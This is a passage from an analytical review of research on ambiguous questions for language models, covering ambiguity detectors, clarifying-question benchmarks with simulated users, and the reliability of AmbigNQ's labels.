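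Their main score measures how well a system avoids errors if it refuses the answers it trusts least. It is 0 for refusing at random and 1 for always refusing wrong answers first. These are results for Qwen3-14B:

| Uncertainty measure | Dataset | Alone | With true labels | With predicted ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | AmbigNQ | 0.421 | 0.471 | 0.513 |
| All six measures | AmbigNQ | 0.555 | 0.575 | 0.571 |
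| Semantic entropy | TriviaQA | 0.641 | 0.673 | 0.759 |
| All six measures | TriviaQA | 0.787 | 0.788 | 0.795 |
| Mutual information | TriviaQA | 0.204 | 0.196 | 0.568 |

Ambiguity labels help on AmbigNQ, but only by 0.02 when the system already has all six measures. On TriviaQA, where another language model supplied the labels, adding them to the six measures makes almost no difference.

Surprisingly, predicted ambiguity often works better than the true labels. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a probability carries more information than a yes or no, but that can't fully explain the result for mutual information in the last row. Mutual information measures how much a model's answers depend on earlier answers shown in the prompt. True labels slightly reduced its score, while predicted ambiguity nearly tripled it. The ambiguity predictor has presumably also learned something about which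 questions the model gets wrong, so not all of its gains are evidence that ambiguity matters.

One of the paper's examples is "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?", which can have the answer 256, or 21 if the question refers only to levels before the difficulty stops rising. Adding the ambiguity signal to semantic entropy lowered the predicted chance of error from 73.8% to zero, although the predictor gave this question an ambiguity of only 0.53, compared with 0.44 for a question about how many lines a sonnet has.

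### Why the results disagree

Put side by side, these studies seem to contradict each other:

| Study | What the detector must tell apart | Varying answers | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | AmbigNQ's two kinds of question, with passages | AUROC 0.49–0.56 | AUROC 0.56–0.63 |
| Staliūnaitė and colleagues | AmbigNQ's two kinds of question, without passages | AUROC 0.54–0.55 | AUROC 0.69–0.73 |
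| *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* | Relabelled factual questions | F1 49.7 and 2.4 | F1 61.3 and 85.7 |
| *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* | Original questions and their rewrites | – | Accuracy 91–95% |
| Tang and colleagues | Ambiguous questions to which the model has several answers, and ones to which it has one or none | – | CircleClar |

The two studies that used AmbigNQ's own labels report fairly similar results for using varying answers to detect ambiguity, with or without passages. The higher scores come from methods trained on labelled questions or from easier comparisons. ARCHIVE, for example, was trained on thousands of queries from the benchmark it was tested on, while the entropy method required adjusting only a cut-off.

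The choice of test set can matter more than the method. Intent-Sim, a 2025 detector, writes a clarifying question, simulates ten user replies and measures how much they differ. With Qwen2.5-14B, its scores in *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* imply an accuracy of about 36% on QuireQA's factual questions and 66% on quiz questions that GPT-4o had made ambiguous by removing details. The omission is obvious in a quiz question such as "Who directed that movie?", whereas QuireQA requires a detector to know that Billy Preston could be a musician or a basketball player. The cut-off probably matters too, because Intent-Sim classified most of the QuireQA questions as ambiguous. AUROC would have removed the effect of the cut-off, but the paper reports only F1.

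The studies also disagree about whether passages help to detect ambiguity. Chen and colleagues say that passages hide it, but ARCHIVE's F1 on ambiguous questions rose from 61.3 to 76.8 when it received retrieved passages. The results may differ because Chen and colleagues wanted a single answer each time, which a passage makes easy to choose, whereas ARCHIVE is designed to give every answer that the passages support. The size of ARCHIVE's gain is doubtful, however, because a method that called every question ambiguous scored 49.7 without passages and 54.3 with them. Its score could not have changed if both tests used the same questions.

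A simpler explanation for the older detectors' low scores in Tang and colleagues' test is that the main datasets contain only questions that are ambiguous in the ordinary sense, and the labels divide these questions by how many of the answers a model can give. A perfect detector of ordinary ambiguity would therefore give every question the same score, for an AUROC of 0.5.

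## Tests in which the system can ask and is answered

In a dialogue test, the system gets a reply to its clarifying question and has to use it, so the question gets credit only if it leads to a better answer. AmbigNQ gives no credit for clarifying questions. On CLAMBER, annotators judged whether ChatGPT's questions would help, but nobody answered them. A dialogue test exposes two failures that the other tests miss: asking about a difference that doesn't matter, and asking a good question but ignoring the reply.

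### CAmbigNQ: one question, three stages

CAmbigNQ, the dataset from *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA*, contains 5,653 ambiguous questions from AmbigNQ. Each has a clarifying question in a fixed format, which names a category and gives one option for each reading. InstructGPT drafted the clarifying questions from AmbigNQ's disambiguated questions, and seven students checked the drafts and revised 72%.

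A system has to detect that a question is ambiguous, write a clarifying question, and answer the original question once for each option the clarifying question offers. The best F1 scores were 61.3 for detecting ambiguity, 25.1 for writing the clarifying question, and 40.5 for answering.

AmbigNQ lists three answers to "Who is the current chairman of African Union commission?": Moussa Faki Mahamat, Nkosazana Dlamini-Zuma and Jean Ping. It presumably lists all three because of its rule about the three most recent events. The reference clarifying question is "Which chairman: 4th, 3rd, or 2nd?"

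In the first stage, a small classifier reads the question and some Wikipedia passages. It found only 61% of the ambiguous questions, and if it misses one, the system never asks for clarification. Labelling every question ambiguous would give a higher F1 than the classifier's (67 against 61.3) but a lower accuracy (50% against 64%).

In the second stage, a model wrote "Which chairman: 2017 or 2012?" Both options are valid, because Faki and Dlamini-Zuma took office in those years, but the scoring compares strings and counted them as wrong. The F1 of 25.1 is therefore too low. Even two human editors wrote identical clarifying questions only 39% of the time. The model also left out Ping, which is a real and typical error, since it offered two options on average and the references have 3.4.

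In the third stage, another model answers the question with each option attached. If it gave Faki for 2017 and Dlamini-Zuma for 2012, it would have a precision of 1, a recall of 0.67 and an F1 of 0.80. In practice, the model often gave the same answer for different options. Even with the reference clarifying questions, it produced only 2.5 different answers per question.

The three published scores don't show how these errors add up, because the second and third stages received only questions already known to be ambiguous. The final answers do show it:

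| What the system has to do itself | F1 of the final answers |
|---|---|
| Answer, given the reference clarifying questions | 55.8 |
| Write the clarifying questions and answer | 39.6 |
| Detect ambiguity, write the clarifying questions and answer | 27.3 |

Adding detection lowered recall from 31.1 to 19.9, about as expected if the ambiguous questions the classifier missed scored zero. A stronger model did better at the last stage. ChatGPT, given the reference clarifying questions in a conversation, included a correct answer 51% of the time, compared with 36% for the older model trained on the dataset.

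CAmbigNQ still doesn't test whether a user could answer the clarifying question, because a program tries every option in turn. If the options are the fourth, third and second chairman, someone who wants to know who the current chairman is can't tell which to pick. A version of the question with years would be easier to answer, but it scored badly.

### When is asking worth the trouble?

If a wrong answer is as bad for a user as five extra turns of conversation, a clarifying question is worth asking only when it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 20 percentage points. How bad a wrong answer is compared with an extra turn depends on the user and the subject, so *Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2023) uses a budget instead. A system scores every question by how much clarification should help, and may ask about only the highest-scoring ones, such as the top 10%.

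A detector should give an input a high score only when the user's intent is unclear and the model would know the answer once the user explained. If the model lacks the fact, asking wastes the user's time. When the system could ask about only 10% of inputs, choosing them with Intent-Sim, Zhang and Choi's detector based on simulated replies, improved performance twice as much as choosing them at random.

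How much asking can help depends on how often users intend each reading. Zhang and Choi measured this on AmbigNQ's questions, first counting every reading equally and then weighting the readings by the answers that Natural Questions annotators had originally given, as a stand-in for what users mean. Clarification raised GPT-3's accuracy from 22.7% to 40.8% with equal weights, and from 51.8% to 61.8% with the annotators' weights. When most people mean the obvious reading, a model does much better without asking, so asking adds less. Three of the four Llama 2 models also gained less with the annotators' weights.

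The second result also puts the doubling in perspective. If asking about every question adds 10 points, asking about a random tenth of them adds one point on average, and doubling that gives two. Yet at least 10% of the questions must have gone from wrong to right, so a perfect selector with the same budget would have gained all 10 points. (This assumes that the doubling applies to GPT-3 on factual questions, which was only one of the settings tested.)

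These figures also overstate the benefit of asking, because GPT-3.5 could see the list of readings when it wrote the clarifying questions. Many of these questions weren't worth asking. When Zhang and Choi sorted examples by type, 44% of the ambiguities in factual questions were cases such as "When did West Germany win the World Cup?", which a short list of answers would settle.

With W. Bradley Knox, the same researchers later built a disadvantage for asking into training. Zhang and colleagues simulate one user for each reference answer and score a model's first reply by the share of users who end up with the answer they wanted. Suppose one user wants the date of the Harry Potter premiere and another wants the date of the cinema release. Replying "16 November", the cinema date, satisfies only the second user and scores 0.5. Asking which date they mean scores 1 if the model then gets both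 dates right. If the model knows only the cinema date, asking also scores 0.5, and training favours the direct answer when the scores are tied.

This is a sensible way to discourage pointless questions, but it puts almost no penalty on asking, because any improvement justifies a question. It also gives a rare reading as much weight as a common one. Besides the 4 to 5% gain in F1, the training made small models 3% more accurate at deciding when to ask.

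### InteractComp: asking beats searching

Search agents, which are language models that run a series of web searches before answering, can also deal with uncertainty by continuing to search. *InteractComp* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contains 210 questions that searching can't settle. For each one, annotators chose an obscure target and a popular lookalike, and described only what the two have in common. One question describes a team sport in which players take turns hitting a fast projectile that the other side tries to intercept. It sounds like baseball, but the answer is hornussen, a Swiss sport played with a plastic puck.

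The details that distinguish the target go to a simulated user, played by GPT-4o, which can reply only "yes", "no" or "I don't know". In each of up to ten rounds, the agent can search, ask or answer. Deng and colleagues also tested models with only one of the two tools, and with the hidden details supplied from the start. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Search only | Ask only | Search and ask | Given the hidden details |
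|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.5 | 25.2 | 13.7 | 67.9 |
| OpenAI o3 | 8.8 | 12.9 | 10.0 | 71.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8.3 | 15.2 | 11.7 | 65.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.3 | 15.7 | 7.5 | 59.1 |
| GPT-4o | 7.8 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 40.9 |

GPT-5 scored 13.7% when it could both search and ask questions, the best result among the 17 models tested this way. None of the eight models tested in every condition did better with both tools than when they could only ask questions, and GPT-5 did much worse. A likely reason is that the models searched when they should have asked.

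Deng and colleagues blame overconfidence, and they have good evidence for this in GPT-5's case. On a sample of 50 questions, its accuracy rose from 16% to 40% when it had to ask at least eight times before answering. Claude Sonnet 4 improved from 4% to 16%, but GPT-4o mini did not improve. GPT-4o mini already asked more than twice as many questions as GPT-5, and only 22% of them were useful, compared with 38% of GPT-5's. Letting the simulated user reply in full sentences raised GPT-5's score on the whole set to 25.7%, still far below 67.9%.

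However, the benchmark makes asking look more useful than it is. Most people who wrote the description would probably mean baseball, which also fits it, but the user in this test always means the obscure alternative. The annotators also revised any question that at least two of three models, including GPT-5, could answer without asking. The low scores without asking are therefore partly a result of the benchmark's design.

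The prompt also prohibits agents from asking the user to confirm a complete candidate answer, so they can't ask the most natural question, "Do you mean baseball?" They have to find a feature that separates baseball from a sport they may not have thought of.

### DiscoBench: ambiguity in the middle of a search

Newer models do better on DiscoBench, but they still often fail to ask. Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, built its 211 questions, mostly in Chinese, from chains of facts. They then removed or changed details at one to three points in each chain, which gave 463 ambiguities of four types:

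| Type | Share | Example | Possible answers | What the user can add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | 38% | Which game by Pathea Games won an award? | *My Time at Portia*; *My Time at Sandrock* | The name of the award |
| Factual inaccuracy | 27% | Which country is the "Land of Hajimi"? | None | It was the "Land of Windmills" |
| Version | 24% | Whom did a certain footballer replace in a March or April match? | Wang Gang; Cao Yongjing | The date of the match |
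| Criteria | 11% | Which city has one of the top three beer festivals? | Munich (in the world); Harbin (in China) | Which ranking |

The factual inaccuracies, like CLAMBER's invented animals, aren't ambiguous by the ordinary definition. For the other types, a wrong guess can go unnoticed. The full question about Pathea Games continues to the publisher of the game's predecessor, then to another of that publisher's games. An agent that picks *Portia* still finds a publisher and carries on, with no sign that it picked the wrong game.

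Gemini 3 Flash plays the user and releases a prewritten clue if the agent asks about the right thing. Under the neutral prompt, agents can ask but get no warning about ambiguity. The guided prompt tells them to look out for it. The detection score is the F1 for asking at the right points, and it falls if an agent asks needlessly or about the wrong thing. Each cell gives the neutral result, then the guided one:

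| Model | Correct final answers (%) | Detection F1 | Questions asked per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 43.1 / 50.2 | 61.9 / 73.9 | 0.84 / 1.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.8 / 53.1 | 64.5 / 75.6 | 0.81 / 1.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.8 / 38.9 | 48.9 / 68.9 | 0.58 / 1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 35.5 / 38.9 | 48.6 / 63.7 | 0.64 / 1.10 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 29.4 / 35.1 | 42.4 / 71.0 | 0.54 / 1.14 |
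| Qwen3.6-Max | 12.3 / 14.6 | 16.0 / 51.8 | 0.07 / 0.42 |

The tasks contain 2.2 ambiguities on average, so under the neutral prompt even the best agents asked less than half as often as they should have, although some went wrong before reaching the later ambiguities. Gemini answered 81% of unambiguous questions correctly, and Doubao 71%. A warning made every model in the table better at detecting ambiguity, but it raised average final accuracy across ten models only from 28.6% to 33.7%.

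Tao and colleagues also compared what agents did at 146 ambiguous points that nine models had all reached. Agents that searched and then asked got past the point 93.4% of the time. Agents that guessed succeeded 56.5% of the time after at most three searches and 51.9% of the time after more than three.

Asking helps, but partly because the clue is written to resolve the ambiguity. A success rate of about half could also come from guessing between two candidates. Tao and colleagues describe searching heavily without asking as a major failure mode because it does worse than a quick guess. But agents probably search more on harder questions, which would produce the same pattern even if the extra searches did no harm.

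They also conclude that knowing when to ask and asking well are separate abilities. The better evidence for this is MiniMax-M2.7, which asked about as often as Claude Opus 4.7 but got past the point after only 61% of its questions, compared with 88% for Opus. Their clearest example is Qwen3.6-Max, which almost never asked but asked about the right thing 94.7% of the time when it did. However, that percentage is based on perhaps 20 questions.

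### Research reports on incomplete requests

A wrong guess wastes more time when the result is a long report. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested deep research agents, which search and read for some time before writing a report with citations. To find out what people leave out of their queries, they had three junior researchers use such an agent for two weeks and revise each query until the answer satisfied them. The final version added information in 176 of 203 revised queries, most often a limit on scope (45% of the 176) or a precise technical term (37%).

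Wen and colleagues then had a language model remove such details from the queries in three existing benchmarks. This is how the agents responded when all these details were missing. Each cell gives the percentage of runs in which the agent asked, stated an assumption, or showed no sign of noticing:

| Agent | ResearchQA | ScholarQA-Bench | DeepResearch Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 18 / 8 / 74 | 13 / 14 / 73 | 13 / 33 / 55 |
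| DR Tulu-8B | 0 / 13 / 87 | 1 / 13 / 86 | 1 / 51 / 48 |
| Tongyi-DR | 1 / 6 / 93 | 1 / 16 / 84 | 2 / 18 / 80 |

GPT-5.4 asked for clarification far more often than the models in Su and Cardie's test of single replies, but the queries it received were also missing much more information. When only the limits on scope were missing, it asked in less than 2% of runs.

When all the details were missing, the reports met 26 to 65% less of the original requirements, depending on the agent and benchmark. For example, one query was about inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, after tonsil surgery. Without the mention of surgery, DR Tulu wrote mainly about patients who cough up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. The reports' citations supported their claims about as well as before, so a reader could easily trust such a report.

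But that report is a reasonable answer to the query DR Tulu received. It is scored against a request the agent never received, so the scores measure how much the missing information hurt the report, not how badly the agent handled its absence.

Stating an assumption didn't seem to help. In three of four conditions, runs in which the agent stated one lost more points than runs in which it noticed nothing missing. Wen and colleagues suggest that the losses were larger because agents notice the worst omissions. The scoring also doesn't count the main benefit of stating an assumption, which is that the user can spot and correct a wrong one. The study had no simulated user to answer an agent's questions, so it can't show how many of the lost points asking would have recovered.

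### What a simulated user can't show

In Zhang and colleagues' evaluation, GPT-4 plays the user. It is given the intended answer and writes a reply that leads to it. If the system asks "Which chairman: 4th, 3rd, or 2nd?", a simulated user whose intended answer is Moussa Faki can choose the fourth. The researchers discard replies that contain the answer itself, but the simulated user still has an advantage over a real one, who asked the question because they didn't know the answer.

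Real users may also not know what they mean until they have seen an answer. The three researchers in Wen and colleagues' study added their missing details after reading a report that didn't satisfy them, and it isn't clear that they could have supplied them if the agent had asked at the start.

Deng and colleagues compared their simulator, GPT-4o, with two annotators who answered 100 of the agents' questions using the hidden details. Both annotators' agreement with GPT-4o was good (kappas of 0.76 and 0.69). This shows that GPT-4o answers from the details about as a person would, but not how somebody with a question of their own would reply, or whether they would bother to reply. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user may not reproduce the noise and unpredictability of real conversations.

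The usual objection to clarifying questions is that they annoy people, which tests with simulated users can't measure. The CAmbigNQ paper reports a small preference test with real people. For each of 100 ambiguous questions, three crowdworkers compared answering a clarifying question first with getting a list of all the readings and their answers. The majority preferred the clarifying question in 59 cases and the list in 33, with no majority in the other eight. All three workers preferred the clarifying question in 23 cases and the list in five, and those five all had three readings or fewer.

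This is decent evidence that people don't mind a clarifying question when the alternative is a long list. But the workers were judging other people's questions, and a single direct answer wasn't one of the choices. Also, all 100 questions were ambiguous, so the test can't measure how people react to a needless clarifying question.

Systems might often ask for clarification unnecessarily. Of the questions that CAmbigNQ's classifier called ambiguous, 38% had only one answer. Newer models might not do much better. If GPT-4.1 asked for clarification whenever it labeled a question ambiguous, it would ask about roughly half of the unambiguous questions in Su and Cardie's sample.

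## What happens when the labels are checked again

Scores on AmbigNQ, ASQA and the tests derived from them depend on people's judgments about what each question can mean. In 2026, researchers rechecked a sample of AmbigNQ and reversed about a third of the "ambiguous" labels in it. Most reversals came from a stricter definition of ambiguity, not from mistakes by the crowdworkers.

### What the original agreement figures measure

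The builders of both datasets measured agreement, but each figure compares something different:

| Dataset | What the figure compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ | Answer lists that two workers made independently | F1 of 60.8 |
| AmbigNQ | Questions where both lists survived validation unchanged | 76% |
| AmbigNQ | Validations by workers and by two of the paper's authors, on 50 items | F1 of 89.0 |
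| ASQA | The wording of two paragraphs that answer the same question | ROUGE-L of 49.6 |
| ASQA | Questions whose readings the annotators did not dispute | 93% |

For this dataset, the F1 of 60.8 measures how much two people agree when each finds answers alone, while the F1 of 89.0 measures how much people agree when deciding which answers found by others to accept, which is much easier. Suppose one worker finds the sack totals of both Clay Matthewses and another finds only the son's. Their lists have an F1 of 67. A validator who sees both lists will probably keep both totals, as will an author who repeats the validation, and the F1 between those two is then 100.

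The score of 89.0 is weak evidence that the lists are complete. Min and colleagues skipped validation for the 37% of questions where the two workers' lists matched exactly, so if both workers stopped at the obvious answer, nobody checked for others.

Differences that the validators accepted also lower the average F1 of 60.8. Exact matches contribute 37 points, which leaves 23.8 for all the other questions. For 39% of the questions, the lists differed but the validator accepted both. Even if those questions supplied all the remaining points, their average F1 would be only about 61. Some of the differences must be spelling. For about 150 development questions, the validator accepted one list with a single answer and another with several. For the remaining 24%, the validator changed something because one worker had missed a valid answer or included an invalid one.

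If one worker often misses a reading, several workers together will find more ambiguous questions than one. In the training set, where each question had a single worker, 47% of the questions have more than one answer. In the development set, which comes from the same part of Natural Questions, the share is 59% if a question counts when at least one of its accepted lists has several answers. Both figures would result if 63% of the questions were really ambiguous and each worker noticed 75% of those. One worker would then find 0.63 × 0.75, or 47%, of all questions ambiguous. Two workers would both miss 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6%, of the ambiguous questions, so at least one would notice the other 94%, which is 59% of all questions.

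These values are chosen to fit, and they assume that the two workers' oversights are unrelated. Both workers used the same search engine and probably opened the same page first, so the real share could be higher. But a second worker also adds more doubtful readings, and some of them get past the validator. Similarly, NQ-Open's development questions, with one annotator each, average 1.2 different reference answers, while its test questions, with five annotators each, average 1.8.

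Min and colleagues also compared their answers with the older ones in NQ-Open. For 29.4% of the development questions, AmbigNQ's list doesn't include the NQ-Open answer. They examined 50 of these and judged AmbigNQ right in 46. In 22 cases, the datasets mostly had different strings for the same answer, and in 11 the NQ-Open answer was wrong. For example, NQ-Open gives John Fitch as the first person to enter the National Inventors Hall of Fame. Fitch was the earliest-born member, but he entered in 2006. Thomas Edison, AmbigNQ's answer, entered in 1973.

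That is a good result for AmbigNQ, but the researchers were checking their own dataset and were fairly lenient. For example, one question asks who did the artwork for Pink Floyd's *The Wall*, and AmbigNQ's second reading asks for the film's cinematographer, which is a strained interpretation.

ASQA's agreement figure is even less informative about ambiguity. Stelmakh and colleagues compared their 49.6 with 16.9 for ELI5, a dataset of long answers from a Reddit forum, and concluded that ASQA has a clearer notion of a correct answer. They also warn that both ASQA annotators saw the same readings from AmbigNQ, which may have inflated the figure. A stronger criticism comes from their other experiment, in which people who saw only the question missed nearly half of the reference answers but still had a ROUGE-L of 45.8, against 49.4 for people who saw the readings. The question-only group had a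 slight advantage because its score used the better match out of two references. If missing that many answers lowered the score by only about four points, ROUGE-L agreement hardly measures whether two people found the same readings.

ASQA's annotators doubted the readings of 474 of the 6,790 questions (7%), though Stelmakh and colleagues note that some of the doubts may have been misunderstandings. The annotators' job was to write a paragraph from the readings they were given, so the 7% covers readings that looked wrong, and we can infer little from it about readings that were missing.

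### QuireQA: ambiguous only if the answers conflict

*Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (the paper behind the ARCHIVE detector) applies a stricter definition. A question is ambiguous only if it has two valid answers that can't both hold under a single interpretation. In practice, annotators asked whether one response could contain both answers without making either of them wrong, irrelevant or misleading. If so, they merged the answers into one interpretation. The guidelines describe three kinds of merger:

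| What the answers have in common | Question | Merged answers |
|---|---|---|
| They form a list | Where was *Pirates of the Caribbean 2* filmed? | The filming locations |
| They give the same thing in more or less detail | Where is the oldest bristlecone pine tree? | A peak, a state and a country |
| They are aspects of one thing | Who sings "Crazy Little Thing Called Love"? | The band and its vocalist |

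AmbigNQ labels the bristlecone pine question ambiguous, with a separate reading for each level of detail. But all the readings give the location of the same tree. A system can name the peak, the state and the country in one sentence, so it would be silly to ask the user which one they meant.

The researchers drew 2,000 questions from AmbigNQ, removed 321 whose answers change over time, and went through the other 1,679 by hand. They made these changes (a question can appear in more than one row):

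| Change | Questions | Share of 1,679 |
|---|---|---|
| From ambiguous to unambiguous | 206 | 12.3% |
| From unambiguous to ambiguous | 15 | 0.9% |
| Wrong or outdated answers corrected | 73 | 4.3% |
| Missing answers added | 56 | 3.3% |

After these changes, 414 questions were labeled ambiguous. Since 206 had lost that label and 15 had gained it, about 605 must have had it before. The stricter definition therefore reversed about 34% of AmbigNQ's "ambiguous" labels but only 1.4% of its "unambiguous" ones.

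The 34% is much higher than the 7% of questions that ASQA's annotators disputed. They accepted AmbigNQ's idea of ambiguity and objected only when a reading looked invalid. "In which country is the tree?" is a valid reading under that idea, so they had no reason to object.

The 15 reversals in the other direction look suspiciously few. If the rough estimate above is right, nearly a third of the questions that a single worker labelled unambiguous have another reading. Many of those readings may fail the stricter test, and the time-dependent questions were already gone. However, the researchers added supporting Wikipedia passages for only 196 of the 1,679 questions. It takes far less work to spot a bad reading in a list than to find a missing one, so their check was probably better at spotting bad readings.

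Two of the researchers independently labelled 150 questions and agreed on 88% of them, with a kappa of 0.81. That is high, but the sample came from all of QuireQA and included 50 fragments such as "what is the", which are easy to classify. If all 18 disagreements were about the other 100 questions, agreement on those was 82%. The kappa also covers four classes of query and doesn't show how reliable the 206 reversals are.

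The merging test also leaves room for judgement. "Atlanta is the capital of the American state and Tbilisi is the capital of the country" is a single response with nothing false in it. The Georgia question stays ambiguous only because half of that response is irrelevant to whoever asked. It is much less clear that the date of a London premiere is irrelevant to somebody who asks when a Harry Potter film came out. QuireQA keeps the ambiguous label on a similar question about when *The Simpsons* first aired, which has one date for the original short and another for the prime-time show.

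### AmbigQA-HQ: 100 repaired questions

Tang and colleagues needed complete answer lists to test their CircleClar method. They put together AmbigQA-HQ, which has 96 questions selected from AmbigNQ and four new ones, and they checked each question's readings and answers by hand. They describe several kinds of error:

| Problem | Question | AmbigNQ's version | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splits one request in two | When did the Winter Olympics begin and where? | One reading for the date, one for the place | Exclude |
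| Changes the question | Who landed the first quad jump in figure skating? | One reading adds "first woman" | Exclude |
| Reading is still ambiguous | Who is the girl in ZZ Top's "Legs" video? | One reading has three women as its answer | Give each woman a separate reading |
| Reading has no support | When did *The Haves and the Have Nots* start? | Adds the dates of three episodes from 2017 | Remove the episodes |
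| Readings repeat | Who made the song "Total Eclipse of the Heart"? | Six readings, but only two answers | Merge them into two |
| Answer is wrong | When was the first *Texas Chainsaw Massacre* film made? | Filmed in July 1974 | Filmed in July and August 1973 |

The team also added readings that the original workers had missed. The examples show what can go wrong but not how often, because the team was choosing good questions rather than estimating an error rate.

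Some of these errors come from the instructions given to AmbigNQ's workers. For "Who has the highest number of likes on Instagram?", the workers wrote one reading each for 2017, 2016 and 2015, following the rule about the three most recent events. Tang and colleagues excluded the question because "highest" has one answer and adding a year changes what the question asks.

Models score much better on the repaired questions. These are the results when a model gets a single request for all plausible answers:

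| Model | Dataset | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | AmbigNQ | 22.5 | 78.8 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | AmbigQA-HQ | 39.9 | 80.0 | 41.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | AmbigNQ | 37.1 | 74.8 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | AmbigQA-HQ | 60.3 | 74.6 | 59.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | AmbigNQ | 54.9 | 61.1 | 46.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | AmbigQA-HQ | 79.2 | 68.6 | 68.5 |

For all three models, most of the improvement is in precision. Incomplete reference lists would produce this pattern, because a valid answer that isn't on the list counts as wrong.

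Wrong reference answers can have the same effect in this test, which counts only the reference answers that a model gives reliably. For example, a model that gives the correct filming date for *The Texas Chain Saw Massacre* won't give the wrong reference answer, "July 1974", so the test drops that answer from the model's reference list. The model's correct date then appears to be made up.

Tang and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to annotation errors in AmbigNQ. That is probably part of the explanation, but the team chose 96 clearly ambiguous questions rather than a random sample, and these may also be easier. If they have more answers on average, precision would rise even with perfect labels, because a model's guesses would have more chances to match. A better test would score the same responses to these 96 questions against both the old and new answer lists.

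The choice of version can change which model scores higher. With CircleClar, GPT-5.5 scores higher than GPT-5.4-mini on AmbigNQ but about five points lower on AmbigQA-HQ, although a gap that size could easily be due to chance with only 100 questions.

### Mistakes and different thresholds

Huang and colleagues needed questions to choose and test their classifier of underspecified questions, but decided not to use AmbigNQ's labels in bulk for two reasons. The crowdworkers differed too much in how readily they saw a question as underspecified. They also had to find every plausible answer in Wikipedia, which made AmbigNQ's notion of ambiguity much finer and more dependent on knowledge than that of the other datasets. A program couldn't reliably convert AmbigNQ's answer lists into yes-or-no labels, so Huang and colleagues used only a few uncontroversial questions that they had checked themselves.

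Annotators can disagree about an ambiguous question because one of them missed a reading or got a fact wrong. They can also disagree without either making a mistake, because they have different thresholds for what counts as ambiguous.

Annotators miss a reading of a question when they don't search widely enough. For the year a computer first had chips in it, NQ-Open gives 1975 and AmbigNQ gives 1962. Min and colleagues found that the first prototype with chips dates from 1962 and the first production model from 1974, so AmbigNQ lacks the answer for the production model. More annotators and longer searches would reduce this problem.

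More annotators would also catch many wrong facts, such as the *Texas Chain Saw Massacre* date. Other answers are outdated, but a worker who gave the right answer in 2020 didn't make a mistake.

More searching doesn't resolve disagreements about the threshold for calling a question ambiguous. Two people can know all the relevant facts about the bristlecone pine and still disagree about whether the question is ambiguous, because one counts every different answer and the other counts only answers that conflict. They can also disagree about how unlikely a reading can be before it stops counting. Almost nobody would intend "the first woman to land a quad jump", while the premiere of a Harry Potter film is a borderline case.

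The two relabelling projects of 2026 also have different thresholds for calling a question ambiguous. Tang and colleagues keep both Jim Steinman, who wrote and produced "Total Eclipse of the Heart", and Bonnie Tyler, who recorded it, as answers to a question about the song. They also keep "Is red bell pepper a fruit or vegetable?" as ambiguous, because botanists and cooks classify it differently. Under the guidelines in *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, an annotator could merge either pair of answers as aspects of one thing. Neither project is wrong. The stricter definition is more useful for deciding whether to interrupt the user with a question, while AmbigNQ's looser one is fine for checking whether a response covers everything the user might want.

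Annotators can also disagree because a text is ambiguous. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, tested this with pairs of sentences instead of questions. Nine crowdworkers judged whether one sentence implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. For "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car" and "The cat was not hit by a car", two chose "contradicts" and seven chose "neither", since "I'm afraid" can express either regret or worry. When a rewrite made it clear which was meant, all nine agreed on each version. Across all the ambiguous pairs, agreement rose from a kappa of 0.12 to 0.67.

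The crowdworkers also accepted 96.7% of the correct rewrites as possible meanings of the original sentence, so people who give different answers can usually see each other's reading once somebody points it out. AmbigNQ's validators did much the same. But the crowdworkers' sentences need no research, whereas a worker who has never heard of a second Clay Matthews can't find that reading by thinking harder about the question.

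### What label errors do to a score

Suppose that 20% of the labels in a yes-or-no test of ambiguity are wrong, at random. (This is an assumed figure, not an estimate for AmbigNQ.) A perfect detector would agree with the labels only when they are right, so it would score 80%. A detector that is right 90% of the time gets credit when it and the label are both right, and also when they are both wrong:

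0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

In general, if a detector is right with probability a, and a share e of the labels is wrong, then:

measured accuracy = e + (1 − 2e) × a

| True accuracy | 10% of labels wrong | 20% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 80% |
| 90% | 82% | 74% |
| 70% | 66% | 62% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

With 20% of the labels wrong, the measured difference between any two detectors shrinks to 60% of its true size. A ten-point improvement looks like six points, which is hard to distinguish from chance on a test with a few hundred questions. Label errors also lower a good detector's score, but it still beats guessing, which scores 50% with or without the errors.

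The same formula works for AUROC if the two classes are the same size. In Staliūnaitė and colleagues' test, internal activations had an AUROC of 0.73. If 20% of the labels were wrong at random, the true value would be about 0.88. Semantic entropy, which is calculated from sampled answers, had an AUROC of 0.54, and the same correction would raise it to only 0.57. Label errors might therefore make a fairly good detector based on activations look worse than it is, but they can't explain why sampling the model's answers works so badly.

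Real label errors are not random, though. Scored against AmbigNQ's original labels, a detector that followed QuireQA's definition perfectly would be right on nearly 99% of the "unambiguous" questions but only 66% of the "ambiguous" ones, for a balanced accuracy of 82%. A reader of these scores would conclude that the detector misses a third of all ambiguity.

In Su and Cardie's test, GPT-4 labelled only 15% of the ambiguous questions "ambiguous". A stricter definition, under which 66% of those questions stay ambiguous, would not improve this result much. Even if every question GPT-4 flagged were among that 66%, it would have found only 23% of them.

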